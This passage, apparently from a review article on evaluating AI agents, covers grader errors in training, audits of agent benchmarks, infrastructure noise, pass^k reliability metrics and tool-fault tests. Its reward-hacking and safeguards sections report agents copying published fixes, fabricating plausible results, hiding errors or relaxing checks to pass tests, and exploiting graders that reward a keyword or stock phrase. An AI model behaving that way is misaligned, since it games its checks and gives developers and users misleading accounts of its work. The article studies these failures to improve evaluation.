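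In training, the effect of grading errors depends on whether the accepted failures have something in common. If the errors are random, a success receives an average reward of 0.95 and a failure 0.10. The difference is 0.85 instead of 1, so the model still improves, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J, defined as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Its theory predicts that a model improves if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

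Now suppose that in all four accepted failures the agent changed the records of both customers named Ana Ruiz, and that the grader checks only record 4417. Such an attempt always earns 1, while a correct attempt earns 0.95 on average. A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by e^(T × average reward) after T units of training, then scales the shares to add up to 100%.

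| Training (T) | Correct (%) | Both records changed (%) | Other failures (%) | Measured success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4 | 36 | 61 |
| 5 | 92 | 8 | 0 | 95 |
| 30 | 77 | 23 | 0 | 96 |
| 60 | 43 | 57 | 0 | 98 |

True success rises to 92% and then falls to 43%, while the measured score rises throughout. The grader's rejection of some correct attempts contributes to the fall. If it accepted every correct attempt, these would earn the same reward as the incorrect attempts it accepts, and true success would level off at 94%.

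Experiments also show that random errors do less harm than errors a model can learn to trigger. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts. When they inverted up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 point of the score from training with correct results, although the uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 60% of it when p is 0.2.

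Inverting the grades of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of 10%. When Plesner and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model predict the test results instead of running the tests, the best score was only 0.704. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.871. Each judge was used to train only one model, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kind of errors they made.

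The most extreme results in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from grader errors that the model could trigger at will. In one controlled experiment, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a judging model tended to approve answers with a stock opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs came to consist of that opening.

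### What each kind of grader misses

| Grader | Main strength | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the code and usually give the same result each time | Miss behaviour that nobody tested; reject valid solutions that differ from the expected one |
| Checks of the final state | Show what changed, whatever the agent reports | Miss skipped steps and changes outside the checked fields |
| A model with a rubric | Can assess writing, layout and reasoning | Gives credit for things it can't see; may change its verdict on the same work |
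| People | Notice problems that nobody anticipated | Take time, cost a lot and disagree with each other |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if it succeeded. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist lists specific checks for both. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven failed on outcome validity and seven on task validity.

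A test can check the final state correctly and still give misleading results. In 38% of the airline tasks in Tau-bench, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks, even if it has no knowledge of the airline's rules.

A state check also has to read the state itself. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports that it has written to a patient's record when it has written nothing, and the grader accepts the report as evidence. The grader uses only the transcript for 60 of the benchmark's 150 tasks that require an action.

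Coded checks can pass work that contains an obvious error. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, used coding models to write 603 checks for office tasks at Scale AI, and every check gave the reference answer full marks. They then changed the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks. None of the 38 graders failed the altered document. In 25 cases the score stayed perfect, and in the other 13 it fell by at most 10.7%, because the wrong number was only one item in a weighted average. Shi and colleagues recommend that work pass only if the essential facts are correct, with partial credit only for the rest. In the address task, an agent that changed the wrong customer's record would then get no credit, even if its message was polite.

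A judging model has different faults. Shi and colleagues' judge gave three identical copies of one document scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5, because the program that prepared the judge's input had dropped the charts. The judge still marked some items about the missing charts as correct. Once a vision model described the charts, the memo scored 0.98.

Human review is often the standard for checking other graders, but it takes expertise. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the experts who wrote the physics tasks read three runs of GPT-6 Astra on their own tasks and explained each failure. A second group checked their explanations against the trajectories. They found correct results that the graders had marked as wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) gives a reason to review failures even when they look like the model's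 fault. Its team found 28 grader defects in a set of programming tasks, including 24 that rejected correct work. The team had first blamed the model in all but one case.

### Audits of agent benchmarks

Several teams audited widely used benchmarks in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents and human engineers examined every SWE-Bench Pro task that an automatic filter had flagged, with five engineers per task. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used bug reports, trajectories and reruns of the reference solutions to repair Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that graders had marked as failures. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran official graders on attempts they had made correct or deliberately spoiled.

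| Benchmark | Audit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 27.4% of 731 tasks broken according to the agents, 34.1% according to the engineers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues | 28 of 89 tasks needed repair |
| Agents' Last Exam | Zhang and colleagues | 27 of 82 graders accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one |
| Tau2-bench | Zhang and colleagues | 57 of 146 tasks had checks too weak to catch an incomplete attempt or an agent that did nothing |
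| DeepSWE | Zhang and colleagues | 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | Zhang and colleagues | A judging model changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks |
| Five computer-use benchmarks | Dong and colleagues | 23 of 150 failure verdicts were wrong |

Most of these figures count defective tasks, not wrong verdicts. A grader that would accept a solution with one block missing gives a wrong verdict only when an agent submits such a solution. Dong and colleagues' 15.3% is a rate of wrong verdicts, but only among recorded failures. In 10.7% of those failures the grader rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken, for example by a search engine that no longer worked. The combined rate ranged from zero on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to 21.7% on WebArena and AssistantBench.

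The audits differ on whether graders are usually too strict or too lenient, mainly because their methods detect different errors. Reviewing failed runs can reveal only where a grader is too strict, and testing a grader on deliberately spoiled solutions can reveal only where it is too lenient. In Agents' Last Exam, where Zhang and colleagues looked for both, 91 of the 158 suspected defects that survived review made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One grader checked the totals in a transformed sales database but not which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

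Repairs to a benchmark can change scores a lot without changing the ranking much. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after it was repaired. Some scores rose by more than 10 points, although the fitted trend implies a gain of about 4.5 points for an agent that had scored 60%. Agents moved by up to three places, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958. The repairs mostly affected hard tasks, and the two weakest agents scored lower afterward.

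Benchmarks also break after release. Twelve of the 28 repaired tasks had broken because software packages, websites or other outside resources had changed. The 2025 audit by Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points. Rerunning the reference solutions regularly would catch many of these faults.

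The audit of SWE-Bench Pro found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best models passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. But many broken tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions, and a model is much more likely to pass those tests if it has seen the published solution. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro.

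### Reward hacking

An agent can exploit a weak grader, find an answer that the environment was supposed to hide, or interfere with the grading itself. The agent doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward. Whether an action counts as reward hacking depends on the task. Looking up a published fix for a bug is good practice in ordinary programming, but in a debugging test it avoids the work the test was meant to measure.

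In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at Cursor, used a model to audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of its successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Jain blocked access to the fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

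Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of Opus 4.8's original 87 points, but it lost only 14 when it could no longer retrieve them. It could therefore solve roughly three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without doing so. Some of the loss may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet. A model that hacks often may still be able to solve the tasks, but its score is a poor measure of that ability.

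Testers can rarely detect shortcuts from the final score, so they have to read trajectories. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 trajectories from the HAL leaderboard for shortcuts, violated instructions and technical faults, and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases, agents doing web research had found the benchmark's answers online. Agents on scientific coding tasks sometimes filled in a plausible result instead of computing it.

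The inspection also found failures that differ greatly in their consequences. An agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card and one that declines to book both score zero, although only the first spends a customer's money. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused all of those failures, since an agent can recover from some of them, but they make it risky to count every failure against the model.

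### Safeguards in training

*MiMo-V2.6* gives an unusually full account of how a developer protects its rewards. For coding tasks, Xiaomi uses six safeguards:

1. It compares the tests with the written specification, and revises or removes tests that demand something the specification doesn't mention.
2. Where a task has a reference solution, it reruns the tests eight times. Tests of the new behaviour must fail without the solution and pass with it, and the results must be the same every time.
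3. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent works out what a correct solution requires, judges the four attempts and compares its verdicts with the test results. Any disagreement sends the task back for review.
4. Xiaomi removes traces of the solution from the environment, such as leftover build files and later versions of the code, and blocks access to published fixes.
5. Another agent searches the environment for ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Xiaomi closes the gaps and repeats the search until the agent finds none.
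6. During training, Xiaomi keeps auditing trajectories, because the model may discover shortcuts that earlier checks missed.

For most coding tasks, a grading agent also compares all the attempts in a group and sets the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before the system calculates the advantages. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests, and one of those two is a hack. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, so without this correction both would get +0.75. With it, the legitimate solution gets +0.875 and the hack gets −0.125, so training discourages the hack.

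Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training. At about 25,000 trajectories per step, that could still mean almost 500 hacks per step, and the figure excludes any hacks the auditors missed. Xiaomi didn't run the same training without the six safeguards, so their separate effects are unknown. It did train models without the grading agent for comparison, and they increasingly wrote code that hid errors or relaxed checks to pass the tests. For the largest model, grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million spent on computing, or about $330,000.

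Developers would save a lot of work if a model could write reliable graders from the task description alone. Zhang and colleagues built a system for this and tested it with GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, its graders rejected 89% of the spoiled solutions but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. J, the acceptance rate for reference solutions minus the rate for spoiled ones, would be 0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34, so a model could still learn from such graders if their errors were random. But the graders probably reject some valid approaches consistently, which would train the model to avoid those approaches.

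### Memory, time and unreliable services

Even a perfect grader gives a misleading result if the computer fails during the run. To test how much this matters, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it used more memory than the benchmark recommends for the task, and the loosest had no limit.

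The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Tripling the recommended resources reduced errors to 2.1% but didn't clearly change the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely then raised the score by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra memory was also helping agents solve tasks. For example, some agents begin a statistics task by installing large software packages, which works only with plenty of memory, while others write the calculation themselves and need much less.

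The effect is smaller on less demanding tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops, so that a brief peak in memory use doesn't end a run.

Time limits can matter more. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench had run out of time, with the share ranging from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a simple harness made for the benchmark. When runs were allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap almost disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of a harness's advantage in a timed test may therefore come from its speed.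 Speed still matters to a company that needs answers quickly, but a researcher who wants to know which tasks an agent can solve should allow more time.

Outside services can affect scores without the tester noticing. Kapoor and colleagues report that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name. Services that route requests to several providers may also use differently *quantized* versions of a model, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Two teams can therefore publish different scores for what they believe is the same model. Anthropic has also seen scores vary with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when it is busy, but hasn't measured the effect.

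Infrastructure problems can prevent a tester from running every task. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for this reason. The 23 missing tasks could change a score on the full set by up to 4.6 points. Infrastructure problems can also interrupt training. Xiaomi had to restart its largest model's training after the network connection to the grader failed.

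Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the agents ran under the same documented conditions. Scores also vary by chance. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for a tight memory limit, which affects every run in the same way.

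## How to measure whether an agent succeeds every time

Variation between identical runs matters to a company that uses an agent, because each customer gets a single run. Testers usually treat this variation as noise and average it out. An agent can average 90% on address changes whether it fails customers at random or always fails the same kind of request.

Four properties need separate measurements:

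- *Average success* is the share of attempts that succeed.
- *Consistency* is how often repeated attempts at the same task end the same way.
- *Robustness* is how much of its success an agent keeps when conditions change, such as when a tool fails or a customer words the request differently.
- *Severity* is how much harm a failure does.

### At least one success, or no failures

Testers run each task several times and report two probabilities, each averaged over the tasks in a test. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. The table compares two imaginary agents.

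| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Succeeds nine times in ten on every task | Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 90% |

Agent A suits work in which a reliable check can trigger another attempt, such as programming with good tests, because a second attempt raises its success rate to 99%. Retrying doesn't help Agent B. It suits unattended work that repeats, such as a nightly report, but only after the company has found the tasks B can't do and given them to people. Until then, B fails as many customers as A.

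For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally hard. Raising a benchmark's overall average to the power k therefore gives the worst case. The usual estimate works task by task. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

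*E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that change data in software products. In its July 2026 results, Kimi-K3 had an average success rate of 73.8% over three attempts per task. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and 58.8% all three times (pass^3), so it failed about 12% on every attempt and had mixed results on 29%. More attempts, or a better way to choose among them, could help with the 29% but probably not with most of the 12%.

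The best model on average isn't always the most consistent. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, part of a competition for agents, GPT-5.2 has the highest pass@1 (0.68), but Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass^3 (0.58, against 0.53 for GPT-5.2). Newer models show the same pattern on Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, a test of questions about spreadsheets and documents. Inkling 2 Small leads on pass@1 with 71.3%, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on pass^5 with 62.5%. Astra isn't among the top three on pass@1, where third place has 70.5%, so its score drops by at most 8 points when it has to succeed five times instead of once.

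A perfect record over a few attempts at a task is weak evidence that an agent will succeed every time. An agent that succeeds in eight out of eight attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 69%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is at least 99% takes about 300 attempts without a failure, at the same confidence level.

### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), also written Tau-bench, introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company has to treat the same request the same way every time. An agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The grader compares the final database with the only correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The customer's wording changes between attempts, so pass^k here measures some robustness to wording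 as well as consistency.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%. So GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and poor on others, somewhat like Agent B.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ²-bench in June 2025 to test agents that have to guide a user who does part of the work. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* is 99.1%, so the telecom tasks are now too easy to separate the best models. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected errors in the older tasks and added voice calls and banking tasks.

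The banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) are much harder. Each of the 97 tasks requires, on average, 19 documents from a collection of 698. Some tools appear only in those documents, so an agent has to find the right page before it can use them. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open. Many agents failed because they handled the requests in the order the customer made them, opening the dispute first.

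GPT-5.2 had the best average at the launch, 25.5%, with a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 had reached an average of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Consistency seems to have improved much faster than average success if that GPT-5.2 result is the baseline, but not if the baseline is GPT-5.2's result with a different search tool, which was an average of 24.7% and a pass^4 of 13.4%. In that setup GPT-5.2's pass^4 was 54% of its average, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5. The two pass^4 scores for GPT-5.2 differ by only four tasks, which could be chance.

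Average scores have risen further since then. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, which is an average, not a pass^k score.

### Whether errors compound

pass^k concerns repeated runs of one task, but a similar calculation is common for the steps within a run. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the run, then it completes N steps with probability p^N. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) puts the argument strongly, describing how even a small error rate per step leads to near-systematic failure on long tasks.

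*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls below half after 69 steps, but with 99.9% accuracy, this takes about 690 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy, which would look negligible on a test of short tasks, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

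Both conclusions assume that the agent never corrects an error and that errors are independent. Real agents break the first assumption whenever they read an error message and try again. Suppose 1% of steps introduce an error, and the agent has a fixed chance of correcting it at each later step. The table shows how often a run of 100 steps ends with no uncorrected error.

| Chance of correction per step | Runs that end well |
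|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

Some errors, such as a refund to the wrong person, can't be corrected. If a tenth of errors are like this, the 91% falls to about 83%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar model, with clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed states. It finds that survival over long runs depends mainly on how quickly the agent detects and repairs its errors.

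Whether errors are independent matters just as much. If an agent makes no errors on 90% of tasks and errs at 10% of steps on the rest, its average accuracy is 99% per step. It completes 90% of its 100-step tasks without an error, whereas it would complete 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares the formula with real runs. It tests agents on segments of work with software services, first separately and then in chains where later segments depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate segments. If errors were independent, it would complete 35% of the 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because a chain can pass without satisfying every check that applies to a separate segment. The failures also occurred mostly at the final delivery and in segments that interacted badly with changes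 from earlier work.

There is also evidence that one error leads to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong outputs into the history. The models' later answers became less accurate. The paper also cites a study of 2,518 trajectories in which agents rarely noticed their own mistakes and often failed to recover from the first. That study is weaker evidence that early mistakes cause later ones, because a hard task can produce both.

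*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful baseline but not an established law. It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to go completely wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which will happen. Testers therefore have to run an agent on 100-step tasks to learn how well it does on them, because they can't calculate this from its single-step accuracy alone.

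### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest study of these properties. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures for them.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs |
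| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence, which it states after each task, matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is |

They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier reviewers had verified. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

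Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which have both since been replaced, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

The size of the lag depends partly on how the researchers built the score. On the tracker, the least reliable agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87. Reliability has less room to rise because it starts at 0.69. As a share of the distance from the least reliable agent's score to a perfect score, the most reliable agent's lead is 70% in accuracy and 58% in reliability. These two leads are much closer to each other than the leads in raw scores.

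More than three quarters of the gain in reliability between those two agents comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 at the lower accuracy and 0.79 at the higher one, without being any better at telling when it had failed. So some of the measured gain in reliability may just reflect higher accuracy.

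The measure of consistent outcomes has a different weakness because it scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For each task it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores a perfect 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker therefore scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only repeated success. An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a consistency of zero, so that version's consistency figures are too low.

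*Discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newer models estimate their overall success rate better, but a company needs discrimination if it wants an agent to hand over the tasks it has got wrong.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues found that tool faults did little harm, but few faults reached the agents. Eight of the 15 agents kept all of their accuracy, and the worst kept 81%. The test program interfered with 20% of calls, then automatically retried each of those up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about one call in 50 returned a fault to the agent.

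A harsher test produced a much larger drop. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) used a program between agents and their tools to introduce permanent, temporary or intermittent faults. Over 1,350 runs, the average score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Many of the faults were permanent, and if an essential tool never works, the best an agent can do is report the problem. The drop therefore reflects both the damage the faults did and how badly the agents handled them.

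The experiment compared two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in three harnesses. When faults occurred, the larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, but the harnesses differed in how well they handled faults. This doesn't show that size never helps, because the experiment covered only two models from one family, and both are far weaker than the best current models.

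An agent is also more likely to meet a fault in a run with more steps. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at each tool step with a set probability. At 10% per step, 65% of ten-step runs meet at least one fault. The paper separates detectable faults, such as timeouts and malformed output, from silent ones, in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong answer. If the customer search returned only the wrong Ana Ruiz, no error message would trigger a retry, so the agent would have to notice that the email didn't match the ticket.

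In the Princeton study, rewording requests reduced agents' accuracy more than tool faults did. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Agents kept between 76% and 96% of their normal accuracy. The losses were small on τ-bench for most leading models, and larger on GAIA for several models. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the same action even if it slightly misreads the request, whereas on the open web a slight misreading can lead to a different search. The researchers cap the ratio of reworded to normal accuracy at 100%, so chance alone can also produce a small apparent loss.

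Switching from text to speech is a more drastic change. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completes 85% of customer-service tasks by text, while voice agents complete 31 to 51% with clear audio. Sierra reports that noise, accents and interruptions reduce the voice agents' rate to 26 to 38%. If an agent mishears one letter of an email address, it can't confirm who the customer is, and everything after that fails. Much of the gap between text and voice comes from the models, though, since the voice agents didn't reason before answering, and text models without reasoning scored about 54%.

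These tests mostly change one thing at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, altered requests and tool faults, which is closer to ordinary use.

### How much harm a failure does

An agent that fails less often can still cost more. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of refund requests and passes each of those to an employee, which costs $5. Another fails on only 2%, but each time it sends $400 to the wrong customer. Failures cost an average of $0.50 per request with the first agent and $8 with the second.

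Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify violations and rate their severity, so the results depend on an old model's assessments of much newer models' work.

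Serious failures are also hard to measure because they are rare. If an agent commits no serious violation in 26 tasks run five times each, its true violation rate could still be about 2%, even if all 130 runs were independent. At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 requests a month would have about 200 serious violations. Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by choosing situations where a serious mistake is more likely, such as when two customers have the same name.

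### What belongs to the model

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark, so their comparisons of models may not hold in other harnesses. They also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, to zero where the model allowed it. This may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

A model's response to reworded requests and the accuracy of its stated confidence are the easiest results to attribute to the model itself, provided every model runs in the same harness and the harness passes on the request unchanged. Attributing pass^k is harder, partly because the company that serves the model can also affect it. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page compares providers of the same model on the airline tasks, with the tasks, simulated customer and grading held fixed.

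How well an agent tolerates faults depends on the whole system. To measure the model's contribution, a tester would turn off the harness's automatic retries and record what the model does after each fault. To measure how severe failures are, the tester would log both attempted and completed actions, then count how often the model tries something harmful and how often the rest of the system stops it.

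## Whether test results predict results in use

A company that deploys an agent may give it different tasks from those in the test, judge its work by different standards and update the harness after testing. Any of these differences can make the test score a poor guide to how well the agent will work for customers. Two recent benchmarks use tasks drawn from commercial use, and METR has compared a benchmark's grades with the judgments of people who maintain the software.

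### Tasks from seven companies

To build AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues worked with seven companies for about a month each and turned the companies' needs into 94 tasks. In these tasks, agents screen job applicants, write investment reports, choose components at the lowest cost, build mobile apps, schedule clinical trial visits and research the technology industry. The researchers tested six models in four products, in 14 of the 24 possible combinations. The overall score, out of 100, is the average over six occupational fields. The table leaves out MiniMax M2.5, which ran only in Claude Code.

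| Product | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64.41 | 39.47 | 50.78 | 48.70 | 43.90 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | – | – | – | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 54.91 | 49.92 | – | – |
| Codex | 53.45 | 47.59 | – | 49.85 | 43.09 |

Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code. The gap was largest in finance (24 points), software (16) and healthcare (13), and below 5 points in the other three fields. The choice of product changed GPT-5.2's score by up to 15 points, but the six models differed by up to 25 points within Claude Code. These results only partly support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the product matters as much as the model.

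The researchers repeated only the best combination, three times. Its 95% interval is about ±4.5 points, not the ±1.83 they report, which is the standard deviation of the three runs. The results therefore can't show whether Claude Code is better than Cursor or Copilot for running Opus 4.6, though the gap to Codex is probably real.

Opus 4.6 also judged many of the answers, so it may have favoured its own work. It agreed with one human expert on 85% of 1,000 decisions and with another on 90%, but this doesn't rule out a preference for its own answers. The procurement results are better evidence because code checks the answers. Opus scored 79 to 88 there, and the best other model scored 74.

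Recruitment had the lowest scores, with an average of 30 and a maximum of 39. In one task, the agent picks six of 24 applicants, and the grader compares those picks with the company's real interview decisions. If the company also picked six, choosing at random would score 25 on average. The agents may be poor judges of applicants, or one company's choices may be hard for anyone to predict. Scoring a second recruiter on the same task would help show which.

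Because scores differ so much between fields, a company's results will depend on its mix of work. Opus 4.6 in Cursor scored 88 in procurement and 39 in recruitment. A company with nine procurement tasks for every recruitment task could expect an average of 83, and one with the opposite mix could expect 44. A benchmark with realistic tasks may still not have a realistic mix of them. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) derives some of its office tasks from abstracted real workflows, but warns that its task groups describe what the benchmark covers and don't estimate the mix of requests in production.

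Lu and colleagues also convert scores into money, estimating that people would charge $154,000 to $231,000 for all 94 tasks and that the best agent delivers $110,000 to $165,000 of that value. The calculation assumes that an investment report with 70% of the marks is worth 70% as much as a finished one, but it may be worth nothing if an analyst has to redo it. Some failures could even cost money. For example, when a procurement problem had no solution that met every constraint, most agents made up a "best effort" answer instead of reporting that the problem was impossible.

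The researchers also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 63% had little confidence that model updates improve their products, 26% had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The 63% represents only 17 companies, so even with a random sample the true share could be from about 42% to 81%. Several of AlphaEval's partner companies also raised their standards during the study as agents improved, so an answer that was good enough at the start might not have been by the end.

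### Requests rebuilt from user sessions

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, start from what users actually asked an agent to do. Their 200 tasks come from sessions on DuMate, an agent platform from the Chinese company Baidu, where several of the researchers work. They rebuild each task as follows:

1. They put the messages and files of a session in their original order, and discard sessions with a single message or little activity.
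2. With help from Claude Opus 4.8, they choose one request and cut the session just before it.
3. They combine everything the user wrote about that request into one instruction, and restore the files as they stood at the cut.
4. Human reviewers remove tasks that are unclear, impossible or unsafe, or that give away the answer.

The agent works in a container that lacks some of the software it needs and still holds old files from the session. The network sometimes fails. The final score, shown in the table as a percentage, gives 30% of the weight to coded checks and 70% to ratings by a judging model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

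| Agent | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
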